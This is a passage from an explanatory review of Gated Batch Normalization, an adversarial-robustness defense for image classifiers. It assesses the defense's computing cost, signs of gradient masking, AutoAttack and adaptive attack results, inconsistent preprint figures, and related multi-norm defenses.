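Results from Maini and colleagues suggest that GBN would also do poorly in a fairer test. Their network trained only on l-infinity attacks withstood l2 PGD on 59.0% of images, and their network trained only on l2 attacks withstood l1 PGD on 49.2%. Both did better against a norm they hadn't trained on than GBN did, even though GBN had trained on two other norms. But Maini's networks were much larger, so size may explain part of the difference.

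The drop against l2 attacks is the more surprising one, because at these budgets l2 should be the easiest norm to leave out. The linear classifier shows why. Let M be the size of its largest weight and S the sum of the sizes of all its weights. The most damaging perturbations then change the classifier's total by these amounts:

- An l1 attacker with a budget of 12 changes it by 12 × M.
- An l-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.03 changes it by 0.03 × S.
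- An l2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 changes it by 0.5 times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. That sum is never more than M × S, so the change is at most 0.5 × √(M × S).

The larger of two positive numbers is at least the square root of their product, so the stronger of the l1 and l-infinity attacks changes the total by at least √(12 × M × 0.03 × S) = 0.6 × √(M × S). The l2 attack always changes it by less than this. A linear classifier that withstands the l1 and l-infinity attacks on an image will therefore also withstand the l2 attack on it, even if it was never trained on l2 attacks.

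Deep networks are not linear, so this guarantee does not apply to them. But it suggests that training against l1 and l-infinity attacks should provide considerable protection against l2 attacks, and GBN seems to have gained less of this protection than expected. Its gates, which AVG does not have, are a plausible reason. No branch was trained on l2 images, so the gates had to classify each one as clean, l1 or l-infinity. An l2 image classified as clean would go to the branch that was not trained to resist attacks.

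### Computing cost

GBN took 31.1 hours to train, compared with 20.4 hours for AVG and 7.7 hours for MSD. AVG and GBN run three separate attacks on every batch, which accounts for most of their training time, while MSD uses only one perturbation per image. GBN also has to process the clean images and train its gates.

Liu and colleagues found GBN about three times slower at test time, and this delay recurs with every image classified, whereas training happens once. The filters run once per image, as in an ordinary network, but every GBN layer also runs a gate and normalizes its input four times.

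At test time, an ordinary BN layer only multiplies each channel by one fixed constant and adds another, so engineers can build both constants into the preceding layer's filters and remove the BN layer. GBN layers can't be removed this way because their constants change from image to image. Hard gating would save some computation, since only the chosen branch has to run, but the network would still need its gates.

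## Do the results hold up, and how has the work been received?

Every accuracy figure for GBN under attack is an upper limit, because a better attack might succeed where the ones Liu and colleagues used failed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how far such figures can mislead. They examined nine defenses without proofs of robustness, all accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven appeared robust because their gradients were useless to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these seven completely and one partially, using attacks fitted to each design.

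Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defenses that held up. GBN is built on adversarial training, so it is unlikely to fail completely. Its lead over other forms of adversarial training is in doubt, because that lead could come from real robustness or from branches and gates that hinder the attacks.

### Warning signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reasons:

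- A one-step attack does more damage than an attack that takes many steps.
- Black-box attacks, which do not use the model's gradients, do more damage than white-box attacks, which have full access to the model.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not produce more errors.

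In each case, a stronger attacker does no better than a weaker one, or does worse, even though it could copy the weaker one. Athalye and colleagues caution that these signs may not cover every case of masking. The signs also do not prove masking when they appear, since a badly tuned attack can produce the same pattern.

### One-step attacks against GBN

In Liu and colleagues' tests, GBN was less accurate under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) than under PGD, which should be the stronger attack. FGSM, the standard one-step attack, computes the gradient once and moves every value in the image by the full l-infinity budget in the direction that raises the loss. PGD can take the same step and then improve on it. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 56.0% under FGSM and 58.1% under PGD with 1,000 steps. On MNIST, it was 89.5% under FGSM and 96.3% under PGD, so the one-step attack caused nearly three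 times as many errors.

The MNIST result may have little to do with GBN. The same network without any defense kept 48.7% accuracy under FGSM and 64.2% under PGD. PGD should reduce an undefended network's accuracy to almost zero at a budget of 0.3, so the attack's settings were probably poor. Other l-infinity attacks lowered GBN's MNIST accuracy to 69.1%, the figure in the headline results, so PGD had failed to find adversarial examples for more than a quarter of the test images.

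### AutoAttack

AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all its component attacks fail. On CIFAR-10, it reduced GBN's accuracy from 80.7% on clean images to 50.9%, while its strongest component alone reduced it to about 59%. The strongest component therefore failed on more than a quarter of the images that the combined attacks caused GBN to misclassify. For TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes a network for classifying an image and its perturbed version differently, accuracy under AutoAttack was only 2.3 points lower than under its strongest component.

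Attacks that come close to the true worst case break mostly the same images, so combining them adds little. Against GBN, different attacks broke different images, which suggests that a further attack would break more. Single-step FGSM also did more damage than any of AutoAttack's components alone.

However, the AutoAttack result is also evidence for GBN. One of its component attacks, Square, randomly changes square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help the attacker, so masked gradients cannot stop it. The accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' network with a single set of BN layers fell from about 50% under PGD to 7% under AutoAttack, while GBN's fell only from 58.1% to 50.9%.

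Liu and colleagues ran AutoAttack only in l-infinity. Their l1 and l2 figures come from separate attacks, and at least one of these, l1 PGD, was weak. It left the undefended CIFAR-10 network with 31.7% accuracy, while the Brendel–Bethge attack, which starts from a misclassified image and follows the boundary between classes toward the original, reduced it to zero. GBN's worst l1 result was 57.7%, less than a percentage point below its score under l1 PGD. Either GBN resists the other l1 attacks well, or its gradients also hindered those attacks. If a stronger combination of attacks lowered its l1 accuracy by another 8 points, to about 50%, that would be level with its l-infinity accuracy, and union accuracy would probably fall too.

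### Attacks on the branches and gates

Anyone who knows how GBN works can design an adaptive attack against its branches or its gates. Liu and colleagues tried both on CIFAR-10. In the first test, the attacker computed gradients through one chosen branch instead of the mixture the gates produce. The table compares the remaining accuracy with the results under ordinary PGD and the headline figures.

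| Norm | Ordinary PGD | Attack through one branch | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 58.5% | 56.4–60.3% | 57.7% |
| l2 | 69.5% | 68.2–69.7% | 68.9% |
| l-infinity | 58.1% | 59.2–61.3% | 49.9% |

In l1 and l2, the most damaging version of this attack lowered GBN's accuracy slightly below the headline figures, which therefore overstate its robustness by about a percentage point. The effect on union accuracy is probably small, because l-infinity attacks cause nearly all of GBN's failures. In l-infinity, this attack was weaker than ordinary PGD.

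Results from video classifiers suggest that an attack made through one batch normalization (BN) branch may achieve little if the gates send the image to a different branch. In *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, Lo and Patel measured 46.4% accuracy when they used the branch for norm-bounded attacks both to generate l-infinity perturbations and to classify the videos. Accuracy was 72.6% when they generated the perturbations through the clean branch and classified with the norm-bounded one.

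In their second test, Liu and colleagues attacked the gates, and GBN kept 71 to 73% accuracy. Ordinary PGD, which does not target the gates, reduced accuracy further in each of the three norms. The gate attack was therefore not a hard test, and its result is weak evidence that GBN can withstand an attack on its gates.

Lo and Patel got a similar result with their own defense, MultiBN, which uses a selector to choose among its BN branches. They designed an adaptive attack to raise the classification loss and the selector's loss together, and the more weight they gave to the selector's loss, the less damage the attack did. They concluded that the attack had failed to break the defense. A single perturbation may be unable to raise both losses well, but the attack may also have been poorly optimized for doing so.

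An attacker could gain a lot by making the gates choose the wrong branch. Lo and Patel's clean branch had only 21.3% accuracy when the attacker generated the perturbations through it, compared with 46.4% for the branch trained for them. GBN's clean branch may be just as vulnerable. A harder test would look for a perturbation that makes the gates choose each wrong branch, then raise the classification loss while keeping the image in that branch.

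Ordinary PGD takes the gates into account, because the gradient passes through them, but that gradient may carry little information. If the gate's weights come from a softmax, the usual function for producing weights that add up to 1, a weight g responds to a change in its own score at the rate g × (1 − g). At a weight of 0.5 the rate is 0.25, but at 0.999 it is about 0.001. When nearly all the weight is on one branch, the gradient would therefore give the attacker little sign that a larger change to the image could switch branches. This is one way GBN could unintentionally mask gradients, although Liu and colleagues' results do not establish that it happens.

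An unlimited attack would be a simple check because it should reduce accuracy to zero, as it did when Lo and Patel ran one against MultiBN. They also found that many-step attacks did more damage than one-step attacks, white-box attacks did more than black-box ones, and larger budgets caused more errors. Liu and colleagues do not appear to report an unlimited attack, and GBN failed the comparison between one-step and many-step attacks.

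### Inconsistent figures in the preprint

Some of the scores in the 2020 preprint cannot all be right. The most serious problems are on Tiny-ImageNet, where GBN classified 43.4% of clean images correctly but scored higher under 10 of 12 attacks. Even its worst l1 result was 44.2%. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under a properly run attack cannot exceed clean accuracy.

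GBN's design offers a possible explanation. If the gates often send clean Tiny-ImageNet images to an unsuitable branch, a perturbation might push some of them to a better one and so correct the mistake. The measurements would then be real, but the attacks would have been helping the classifier. Either way, the measurements are weak evidence of GBN's robustness on this dataset.

In the same tables, GBN's accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet is 39.8% under AutoAttack and 39.4% under Square alone. AutoAttack includes Square, so accuracy under AutoAttack should be no higher. Separate runs of a randomized attack could explain this small gap, and also why union accuracy slightly exceeds l-infinity accuracy.

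On CIFAR-10, a rival defense with separate BN branches, which the preprint calls MBN, kept 40.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 14.5% under Square, a larger discrepancy that chance cannot explain. Liu and colleagues also repeated their CIFAR-10 tests with VGG-16, an older network quite different from ResNet-20. For 7 of 11 defenses, the two networks had identical scores under a black-box attack called NATTACK. So many exact matches are very unlikely unless someone copied figures from one table to the other.

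These errors make small differences in the preprint's tables hard to trust and leave the Tiny-ImageNet comparison with little value as evidence. They do not show that GBN's CIFAR-10 lead is false, and the one involving MBN affects a competing method.

### Citations and use by other researchers

Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, listed 23 works citing the journal article in April 2026. No independent group appears to have published an attack on GBN, so the evidence for its robustness still comes from its designers. By contrast, many other groups have used AVG, MAX and MSD as baselines in their experiments.

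Some work on the same problem omits GBN. In *Parameter-Saving Adversarial Training* (2023), Gong, Dong and colleagues reviewed earlier defenses against several perturbation types, including those of Schott, of Tramèr and Boneh, and of Maini, but did not discuss GBN, which had been public for almost three years. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) presents a defense that, like GBN, routes each input according to its content, but its main comparison is with MSD and a method called ERMC.

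### Other defenses with specialized parts

MultiBN is the method most similar to GBN. Lo and Patel posted it in September 2020, three months before the GBN preprint. GBN puts a small gate in every layer, while MultiBN has one selector, a complete video classifier that processes the input once and sets the branch weights for the whole network. The classification loss also trains this selector, unlike GBN's gates, so it can learn which of its mistakes affect classification.

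Lo and Patel also measured how much accuracy drops when branches are chosen automatically, which Liu and colleagues did not do for GBN. They used UCF-101, a collection of short videos of human actions. When they picked the correct branch by hand, the network classified 83.7% of clean videos correctly and had a union accuracy of 40.7% over clean videos and four kinds of attack. With automatic selection, these figures fell to 74.2% and 34.8%, though union accuracy was still twice AVG's 17.3%. Imperfect selection lowered clean accuracy by nearly ten points, so the gates are a plausible cause of GBN's loss of accuracy on clean images.

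On CIFAR-10, MultiBN classified 94.2% of clean images correctly, only 0.1 point less than an undefended network, so adding a selector does not have to reduce clean accuracy. But the selector was a full ResNet-18, as large as the classifier itself. MultiBN's lead in union accuracy was also much smaller than on video, at 36.9% against 33.7% for MAX. The attacks took only five steps by default, so the true union accuracies are probably lower.

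Gong and colleagues separate the perturbation types more completely. They train one hypernetwork, a small network that generates the weights of a larger one, for each perturbation type. At test time, the method runs all the resulting classifiers on the image and uses the most confident prediction. This needs no gate, but it gives an attacker a reason to make the wrong classifier confident. Gong and colleagues report that the method saves about 80% of the parameters of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

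They justify the separation with Tramèr and Boneh's theorem, which they read as a limit on what a single model can do. But the theorem covers every classifier for the artificial task, including a group of specialists with a rule for choosing among them. The limit therefore applies to both hypernetworks and GBN's gates in that setting. If specialized parts help on photographs, it is because photographs differ from the artificial task or because separate parameters make training easier.

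### Training without batch normalization

Wang et al. (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, took the opposite approach to GBN and removed the BN layers. When they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, removing BN raised accuracy under PGD from 13.57% to 23.56% and clean accuracy from 59.28% to 74.06%, only two points below a network with ordinary training.

If BN is the obstacle, removing it is simpler than adding four branches and a gate to every layer. But Wang et al.'s figures are for PGD attacks, which badly overstated the robustness of Zhang and colleagues' network with shared BN layers. The figures also don't show how a network without BN would compare with GBN against l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks together.

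### Current work on several norms

Many researchers now fine-tune an existing network against several attacks because networks trained from scratch often struggle to resist them all, according to *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025). Among the methods it covers, SAT picks an attack type at random with fixed probabilities, while E-AT adjusts the probabilities to focus training on the types the network resists worst. Unlike AVG and GBN, these methods avoid running every attack at each step. They also need no special layers. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) likewise keeps the network's structure, and adds a training penalty on its output scores to improve union accuracy.

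*Robust CurveMoE* is closer to GBN in approach. Its experts are networks taken from a curve that connects trained models in weight space, and a router chooses among them for each input. On CIFAR-100, its union accuracy was 18.23%, compared with 15.86% for ERMC and 15.21% for MSD. Routing can therefore still bring gains in 2026, but this one is about three points over MSD, a method from 2019.

Widely used models still have the problem that GBN addresses. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports tests of ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. Their average accuracy over several norms was 12.3 points below their l-infinity accuracy, and their worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points below it. For models trained against l-infinity attacks, l1 attacks were consistently the most damaging.

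On CIFAR-10, GBN's union accuracy is only 1.2 points below its l-infinity accuracy. Training on all three norms should narrow this gap, as Maini and colleagues' results with MSD also suggest. But weak l1 and l2 attacks would also narrow it, and GBN has not been tested against AutoAttack in either of those norms.
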